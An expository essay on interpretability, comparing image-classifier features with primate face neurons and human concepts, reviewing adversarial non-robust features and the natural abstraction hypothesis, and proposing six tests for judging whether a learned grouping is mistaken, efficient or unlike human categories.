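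It's less clear that labels drive the learning. Perruchet and Vinter (1998) argue that new features can form without anyone telling people the correct category, as a by-product of paying attention to what they see. That would make people more like DINOv2, which learned without labels, than like a classifier. In *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, Hummel and Kellman (1998) ask what it means to say that experience creates features that can't be derived from the old ones. A nose-and-whiskers feature doesn't have to be new in that sense, because a person or a network could build it from separate detectors for the two parts. People could thus have the combined feature and still point to the nose.

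### Whole faces and separate features

Faces are the standard example of *holistic* perception, in which people respond to the arrangement of the parts as a whole and not just to each part. One sign is that people react more slowly to upside-down faces, even though the parts are the same. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020) describe this difference as robust in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*. However, turning a face upside down only modestly changes the strength of the response in brain areas that respond to faces, and some studies find no change.

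Networks can depend on arrangement too. The car detector in InceptionV1 responds to windows above wheels but not the reverse. But a classifier could also get most photographs right by adding up evidence from separate parts and ignoring their arrangement, because photographs rarely show a face with its mouth above its eyes. To compare a classifier with people, researchers have to show both the same pictures, with the parts rearranged but each part intact.

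Recordings from macaques complicate the human side of this comparison. A macaque's visual cortex has several areas, called face patches, where many neurons respond more to faces than to other things. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) examined two patches thought to encode the identity of a face. It used realistic images of macaques that combined the eyes, mouth, head and body of different individuals. If these neurons responded to whole faces, the effect of changing the eyes should depend on which mouth the image had.

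For two individuals, A and B, the test could look like this:

| | A's mouth | B's mouth |
|---|---|---|
| A's eyes | 10 spikes | 8 spikes |
| B's eyes | 6 spikes | 4 spikes |

In this invented example, changing the eyes lowers the response by four spikes whichever mouth the face has. The interaction, calculated as it was for eyes and nose in a classifier, is 10 − 8 − 6 + 4 = 0. The real neurons were mostly like this, responding to local features and showing very little selectivity for combinations.

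Primates recognise each other partly by the arrangement of their features, but they can have identity neurons that hardly respond to combinations of features. The arrangement may affect other neurons, or it may matter only in how the brain combines the activity of many neurons. Likewise, a network with separate units for eyes and mouth could still classify faces holistically, while a network with composite units might not.

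### Neurons that respond where a face should be

Arcaro and colleagues recorded from face patches further back in the brains of two macaques. They measured selectivity with the same formula that Leavitt and Morcos applied to classes. In the middle patch, selectivity for faces against other images averaged about 0.63, which means the neurons responded roughly four times as strongly to faces. The same neurons responded only weakly to a body shown alone at the centre of view, the usual way of presenting images, so by the usual standards they were specific to faces.

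The researchers then showed the monkey large photographs of whole scenes. While the monkey looked at a fixed spot, the researchers moved the photograph so that each part of the scene in turn fell on the small area to which the neurons respond. This produced a map of the responses, similar to an activation map. As expected, the maps had peaks at the faces. But the neurons in the middle patch also responded where a box hid the face, or where a person wore a mask, a basket or a paper bag. The same object caused a stronger response above a body than elsewhere in the picture.

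A second sensitive spot that responds to bodies, just below the first, would explain much of this. To test that, the researchers rotated headless bodies through eight orientations. The neurons responded most when the missing head's position fell on their usual area, whichever way the body pointed. They also responded somewhat to feet in that area, especially on upside-down bodies, so part of the cue may simply be the end of a body.

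When the face was clearly visible, adding a body made no difference. If a face alone scores *F*, a body alone scores *B*, the two together score *F* and neither scores 0, the interaction is *F* − *F* − *B* + 0 = −*B*. This is negative, as it is when one part can substitute for another. The lack of a body effect also fits the recordings from the anterior patches, where every image contained a complete face and combinations hardly mattered.

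The concept model appeared to fail when it reported the colour of a bird's hidden tail, but a brain also uses context to infer hidden parts. Such inferences are useful as long as they don't replace the evidence when the part is visible. A face neuron responds strongly to a face without a body, whereas the bird model's scores barely depended on the part in question.

Human brains show a related effect. In *The bottom-up and top-down processing of faces in the human occipitotemporal cortex*, people saw faces too degraded to show any features, together with parts of the body. Three face areas responded more strongly than to objects when the body implied a face. When the researchers arranged the body parts incorrectly, only one of these areas still responded more strongly than to objects, and it did so late.

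Arcaro and colleagues also looked for a link between faces and bodies in AlexNet. They showed it 240 images of isolated faces, headless bodies, animals, houses, objects and tools, and compared the activations. In the deeper layers, a face and a body produced activations almost as similar as those for two bodies. Untrained versions of the network showed no such link. AlexNet's labels didn't include faces, bodies or people, so the link presumably formed because faces and bodies appear together in the training photographs. Monkeys that have seen faces on bodies all their lives have neurons with a similar link, although a list of parts would treat faces and bodies as separate categories.

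*Integration of head and body orientations in the macaque superior temporal sulcus* (2025) reports neurons whose response depends on the combination of head and body orientation. This dependence was stronger for upright bodies. On average, the neurons responded most to whole monkeys and slightly less to bodies alone and faces alone.

### When even a face neuron has no name

Researchers can run a search similar to the one for metamers on a single neuron. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) showed macaques images from a generative network, recorded how strongly a neuron responded, and used the responses to choose and alter the next set of images. After many rounds, the images activated face neurons as strongly as photographs of faces did. One neuron fired about 26 spikes per second above its resting rate for human faces, 18 for monkey faces and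 64 for the images generated for it.

The researchers then asked people what they saw. To control for the generator's blurry style, they also showed them face photographs that the same generator had redrawn.

| Images | Answered that there is a face | Average rating for "faceness" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Face photographs redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
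| Images evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Images evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other things | 5% | 1.2 |

When people were asked to click on the mouth, they clicked on about the same spot in photographs of faces but scattered their clicks over the evolved images. When they described an image in one word, their most common answer for the face neurons' images was "monkey", at only 14%. Bardon and colleagues conclude that these neurons respond to visual features that are common in faces, not to the category "face".

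In ordinary photographs, face neurons tended to respond more strongly to images that people found more face-like, and this held even among pictures of objects. A study that used only photographs could reasonably have labelled the neurons "face" and found that the label predicted their responses. But the label fails on images in which the features and the category don't occur together. Labels on a network's units are also most likely to fail on such images.

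One reason for caution is that the neurons came from monkeys and the judgements from people, and a monkey might see more of a face in these images than we do. Another is that the search maximised one neuron at a time, while recognition presumably depends on many, and an image that excites one neuron may not excite the others. The brain as a whole could represent "face" quite cleanly even if no single neuron does, just as a direction across many units can match a concept better than any one unit.

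Recordings from people show that some neurons respond to facial features with ordinary names and others to groups of similar faces that have no name. Cao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Encoding of facial features by single neurons in the human amygdala*, found neurons that respond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. These neurons were in the amygdala and the hippocampus, which process emotion and memory as well as visual information. In the same areas, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus*, found other neurons that respond to groups of visually similar faces. They recorded 3,581 neurons in 19 patients and report that these groups cut across identity, familiarity and broad categories. The features that defined a group also predicted how the neuron would respond to new faces, so the grouping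 is systematic.

A unit that matches no human word may therefore still resemble something in human or monkey vision. Most of the mismatches in this field come from comparing a network's internal features with words, which people use to report the end result of seeing. The macaque's face neurons would also fail to match by that standard. But the resemblance has to be shown in each case, because a few neurons that match no word don't make every such unit human-like. Metamers are stronger evidence of a real difference because they compare the network's answer with a person's answer to the same image. For example, the network recognises a bear in an image where the person does not.

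## Tests for calling a grouping mistaken, efficient or unlike human categories

A unit that no word describes may respond to something real that people overlook, or to a quirk of its training photographs. Comparing it with human and monkey vision can't show which, because resembling human vision doesn't make a feature reliable. Philosophers disagree about how to describe such features, and much of their evidence comes from experiments on patterns that people can't see.

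### Concepts, stand-ins and artefacts

The four kinds of feature that Freiesleben illustrates with sweaters and shoes look like this for a cat.

| Kind of feature | Example for the label "cat" |
|---|---|
| Defines the class | The shape of the animal |
| Likely cue that people also use | Whiskers |
| Likely cue that people don't use | A fine texture typical of cat fur |
| Specific to the dataset | A sofa in the background |

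A composite nose-and-whiskers feature doesn't fit neatly into this table. People use each part as a cue, but they don't require both to be visible before they recognize a cat.

Freiesleben concludes that networks learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, though he doubts that they store the human ones in single units. He argues that networks can't rely only on quirks of their dataset, because engineers routinely reuse a trained network's layers for new tasks and get good results with little new data. He speculates that, for prediction alone, useful concepts that people don't use far outnumber the ones they do.

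He also thinks that networks often give features the wrong weight. If a panda's fur has a texture typical of gibbons, the animal's shape should outweigh it. A feature can therefore be a legitimate cue and still cause errors because later layers give it too much weight, which is a different fault from grouping the wrong things together.

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, doubts that networks have concepts. He argues that they instead form *functional concept proxies*, which play the same causal role as a concept in every task in some set, but not in some task outside it. A person can combine the concept of a bed with other concepts and add new knowledge to it. Boge finds no sign of this in image generators that learned to draw bedrooms but also drew meaningless greyish-violet smudges in them. He infers that such a generator has learned correlations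 between patterns of pixels. He may be right, but the smudges are weak evidence, because the units that draw them may be unrelated to the units that draw beds.

His example from particle physics is better evidence that a network can use a stand-in to classify. Chang and colleagues trained a network to classify simulated particle collisions, then reweighted the data so that they no longer carried information about the mass of a decayed particle. In one of two simulated cases, this alone reduced the network's performance to chance. The network had apparently relied on the mass, although it had no concept of particles scattering or decaying.

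Boge also discusses the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who divides predictive features that people can't make sense of into artefacts and real patterns in the data that only non-human processing can detect. An example of an artefact is the broad wavy bands that sometimes appear in digital photographs of finely striped shirts because of how the camera samples the stripes. A classifier could reliably use these bands to identify striped shirts, but they change when the camera moves, and anyone who took them for part of the shirt would be wrong.

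### Patterns that people can't see but that predict the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports the main experiments on such features. It defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is *robust* if this average stays above zero even when an attacker changes every image in the most damaging way allowed. A useful feature is *non-robust* if the average does not stay above zero under such an attack.

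If *f* is a weighted sum of pixels with weights *w*, and the attacker can make changes of total size *ε*, the worst attack lowers the average by *ε*‖*w*‖:

usefulness under attack = usefulness − *ε*‖*w*‖

Suppose an attack reduces one feature's usefulness from 0.6 to 0.4 and another's from 0.5 to −0.4. The first remains useful, but the second now points to the wrong class. In ordinary training, the second feature helps reduce the loss almost as much as the first, because the loss is calculated without attacks.

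Patterns with low variance are the easiest to attack, since they need large weights to reach a variance of 1. The difference between two correlated parts is one such pattern. In the earlier example, where nose and whiskers agreed in 95% of photographs, their shared direction had 19 times the variance of their difference. If an attacker could change both signals directly, the difference would be about 4.4 times (√19) as easy to shift as the shared direction. A merged feature can therefore be more robust, provided that the task doesn't need the difference.

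To test whether non-robust features predict labels, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier in the ordinary way and used it to alter its own training images. For each image, they picked a target class, changed the pixels slightly until the classifier chose that class, and relabelled the image to match. A person would see, for example, an ordinary dog labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

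| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with targets chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed target for each true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet is a version with a few broad classes.)

The last row uses fixed targets. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that relies on what dogs visibly look like will call the dogs in the test set cats and get them all wrong. The new network reached 43.7% accuracy with ten classes, so it must have learned from the tiny changes. With random targets, a little information from visible features can leak into the labels, but with fixed targets such a leak would lower accuracy.

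In a second experiment, the training images mostly kept the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that also resisted attacks fairly well. Training on images built from an ordinary network's features instead produced an accurate network with almost no resistance.

The second network did get its knowledge from the first classifier, which had seen the correct labels. But that knowledge must have passed through the small pixel changes, since everything else in the pictures contradicted the second network's own training labels or was unrelated to them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a more serious doubt. It argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. High accuracy on the original classification task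 doesn't show that it can, because a feature can help to separate ten classes and be of little use for anything else.

Some successful attacks do not work through predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that add or remove such features from "adversarial bugs", which seem to exploit blind spots of one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this, and cite attacks that Nakkiran constructed without using any feature that generalises.

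Non-robust features may also be less strange than the experiment makes them seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many of them respond to small, highly predictive pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. People see the whiskers but wouldn't notice a slight change to them. If this is right, the network differs from human vision in how strongly it reacts to a detail, and the detail itself may have an ordinary name.

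### Would different learners form the same categories?

John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that a wide range of learners, including people and neural networks, will converge on the same categories. An abstraction is a summary that drops most details of a thing but keeps whatever helps to predict the rest of the world. If we know that an animal in a house is a cat, we can predict that there is probably a litter tray too, but knowing the position of each of its hairs would add almost nothing to our predictions about the house. If the world determines which summaries are useful, learners with similar information should arrive at similar ones.

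The strong form of the hypothesis is that there is one best set of abstractions. The weaker form is only that the set of useful abstractions is limited, and that different learners pick different ones from it. Colour words fit the weaker form. Räz (2022) describes in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* how Zaslavsky and colleagues compared the names that speakers of different languages give to the same chart of colours. The languages use different numbers of categories, but each language's division closely matches one calculated as the best compromise between accuracy and compression. Räz notes that changing the number of categories shifts the whole division rather than just splitting one category. Similarly, the boundary a network draws around a nose may depend on how many other features it has to store.

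For a cat's face, the hypothesis predicts more agreement on "cat" than on how to divide the face, because the whole animal matters in more situations than its parts do. It also suggests that composite features should depend on what a network was trained on. A network trained only on portraits gains little from separating nose and whiskers, but one also trained on images of cats washing, drinking and recovering from surgery gains more. If networks with such varied training and plenty of capacity still merged the two, this would count against the strong form of the hypothesis, unless people turned out to merge them too.

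The evidence on whether separately trained networks share features is mixed. The recurring units that Dravid and colleagues studied become more selective in larger models, which fits the hypothesis that features are shared, but they also make up a smaller proportion of all units. The metamer experiments suggest that features are idiosyncratic, since another network may not recognise an image that one network classifies as a bear.

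Attacks designed for one network often fool others, and Ilyas and colleagues suspected that this happens because the networks learn the same non-robust features from the data. They trained five different architectures on the altered images with fixed targets, made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled ordinarily trained networks of that architecture. Five architectures are a small sample, but the result fits Nakkiran's finding that networks can't learn to classify well from attacks he constructed not to transfer.

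Agreement between networks is weak evidence that a category is natural, because they may agree only from having seen the same photographs. ImageNet's many beach photographs, for example, could lead a hundred networks to link the leatherback turtle to sand, and all of them might then fail to recognize a turtle in an aquarium.

### Six tests, in order

These arguments and the earlier experiments suggest six questions to ask about a suspected grouping. The order matters because if a grouping fails either of the first two tests, there is little to judge.

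1. *Does the grouping survive a change of tool?* Besides repeating the artefact checks for sparse autoencoders, researchers should look for the grouping with a different kind of method. Räz recommends combining imperfect methods, on the principle that agreement between them makes a shared result more credible. This works only if their errors are independent. Overlap scores and heatmaps may both start from the same coarse activation map, so they can make the same mistake. Hiding the whiskers and recording the unit's activation would be a more independent check.

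2. *Does the output depend on it?* To test Freiesleben's second condition, functional role, researchers should remove all the units that carry the pattern together. They should also check that the output depends on the combination, since later layers might use a composite unit only for the information it gives about the nose.

3. *Does it fail when the parts come apart?* The test images should show one part without the other in conditions where the network is supposed to work. Real photographs are best for this. Whether to include deliberate attacks depends on the use: they matter more for a camera that controls a lock than for an app that sorts holiday pictures. It's also worth testing several degrees of change. Boge cites work on simulated snow in which heavier snowfall wasn't generally more likely to cause misclassification, so success on the most distorted images doesn't guarantee success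 on milder ones.

4. *What does separating the parts cost or gain?* To answer this, researchers need to train comparable networks with and without the separation and measure accuracy on the whole task. The results of part-based training on ImageNet and the information calculation both suggest that the gain is often modest. But an average over ordinary photographs can hide a large gain on rare ones, so the comparison should include the images from the third test.

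5. *Do other networks form it?* The answer is informative only if the networks differ in the right ways.

| Networks that form the composite | Likely source |
|---|---|
| One training run only | Random starting weights |
| Every run of one design on one dataset | The design or the data |
| Different designs on the same dataset | The data |
| Different designs on datasets where the parts often appear apart | Something more general about the objects or the task |

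6. *Can people learn to recognise it?* Human readability scores measure how well people understand a feature after a few examples. A fuller test would let them practise with feedback and then try new images, including some with only one of the parts. Goldstone's experiments suggest that people can learn to see several components as one, so failure at first sight doesn't mean that a grouping is beyond them. People can sometimes even guess which wrong label a network will give to an adversarial image, as experiments discussed by Boge have found. He replies that those images were a selected subset, on which human and machine recognition still partly agree.

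### From results to verdicts

The third and fourth tests decide between *mistaken* and *efficient*. The last two mostly bear on *unlike*, and on where a grouping came from.

| Results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The grouping disappears with another tool | None, because it probably came from the tool |
| It survives, but the output doesn't depend on it | It may be unlike human categories, but it causes no errors |
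| It causes errors where the network should work, and separating the parts removes them | Mistaken |
| It causes few errors, and separating the parts would cost more than it gains | Efficient |
| It works, but matches no category that people use | Unlike |

If a classifier fails when the parts it groups together appear separately, and giving each part its own feature doesn't help, the fault probably lies elsewhere, for instance in the weight that later layers give each part. A grouping unlike human categories is only unfamiliar if people can learn to recognise it, but the difference from human vision is deeper if they still can't after long practice.

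The verdict can change when the network moves to a new setting. Let *d* be the share of photographs in which only one of the parts is visible, *e* the share of those in which merging causes an error, and *c* the accuracy the network would lose elsewhere by spending another unit on the pair. Merging is the better choice when

*d* × *e* < *c*

Suppose that merging two parts into one unit causes an error in a tenth of the photographs where one part is hidden, and that adding a second unit would lower accuracy on other animals by 0.5 percentage points. If one part is hidden in 2% of photographs, merging lowers accuracy by 0.2 points but avoids the 0.5-point loss, so the grouping is efficient. If one part is hidden in half of the photographs, as might happen with the collared cats in the veterinary clinic, the same grouping in the same network lowers accuracy by 5 points to avoid a 0.5-point loss,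 so it is mistaken there.

This agrees with Boge's definition, in which a stand-in works only relative to a set of tasks. It also means that the complaint "the network confuses nose and whiskers" is incomplete until we know which photographs the network has to handle.

### A nose-and-whiskers unit in two jobs

The tests are easier to compare when applied to one invented unit in a classifier that sorts pet photographs into cats, dogs and rabbits. The unit adds the signals for nose and whiskers, each worth 1.

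Suppose a classifier has a unit that responds to a cat's nose and whiskers together. Suppose also that clustering, masking and a sparse autoencoder all find this combined pattern, and that removing the unit lowers the score for "cat". The unit's output halves when a paw covers the nose or blur hides the whiskers, but the ears, eyes and fur are usually still enough to identify the cat. A network of the same size with separate units for the nose and whiskers does no better on cats and slightly worse on rabbits. Other networks trained on the same photographs also learn the combined pattern. People quickly learn what the unit responds to, and most of them call it a muzzle. The unit is efficient for this task, and it is similar to human categories because it nearly matches an everyday one.

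Now suppose a clinic reuses the network's layers and trains only a new output layer to find cats with lost or damaged whiskers. Of 100 cats, 80 have a visible nose and healthy whiskers, ten have a visible nose but no whiskers left, and ten have healthy whiskers but a nose hidden behind a paw. The unit outputs 2 for the first 80 and 1 for the other 20. If the clinic flags every cat with an output of 1, half of the flagged cats have healthy whiskers, but if it flags none of them, it misses all ten cats that have lost their whiskers.

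The first test gives the same result as before, because the unit is the same. The new output does depend on the unit, but the clinic now cares about the cases where the parts don't appear together. A separate whisker unit would distinguish the two groups of ten perfectly, so the grouping is mistaken for this job. Other pet classifiers have the same unit, but that doesn't make the grouping right here, since nobody trained them to notice injuries either. People's ability to recognise the "muzzle" doesn't help, because a vet needs to know about one part of it.

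The clinic might still succeed with this unit in two ways. If the network also has a separate nose unit, the new output layer can subtract its signal from the sum and recover the whisker signal. A composite loses information only if nothing else in the layer preserves it, so researchers have to check the whole layer before they attribute a failure to one unit. The clinic could also retrain all the layers on photographs with injury labels. Separating the parts would then lower the loss, but the network would need enough examples of damaged whiskers, and partial damage may be harder to detect than the all-or-nothing cases here.

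### New words for machine concepts

Calling the unit a muzzle detector is convenient but slightly wrong, since a muzzle includes the mouth and is still a muzzle without whiskers. Other features don't have even an approximate name. Boge worries that networks will succeed in science by using features for which people have no concept, and he calls this the "Actually Smart Hans Problem". The name reverses the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Physicists needed years of going back and forth between evidence and theory to arrive at concepts such as spin, and Boge doubts that an equally unfamiliar concept would be obvious from a network's activations.

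One proposal is to coin new words for machine concepts instead of using existing words that fit poorly. A word for "nose and whiskers seen as one pattern" would let researchers discuss the unit without suggesting that it responds to mouths. The new word would also make the pattern a human concept by Freiesleben's definition, so a grouping that is unlike human categories today might not remain so.

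Giving a feature a new name may hide an error. Suppose researchers find a unit that responds to huskies on snow and call the pattern a "snowhusk". The name makes a coincidence in the dataset sound like a discovery about dogs, and the classifier still makes mistakes when it sees a wolf in the snow. If the unit is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, a single name can also wrongly suggest that they belong together.

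Räz's point that one image region fits several meanings also applies to new words. Two people who learn a word from the same nine pictures may use it differently. To find out whether they have learned the same meaning, they would need to label pictures that fit one possible meaning but not another, such as a nose without whiskers. Those pictures would also show where the network fails, and a definition of the word ought to include those failures.
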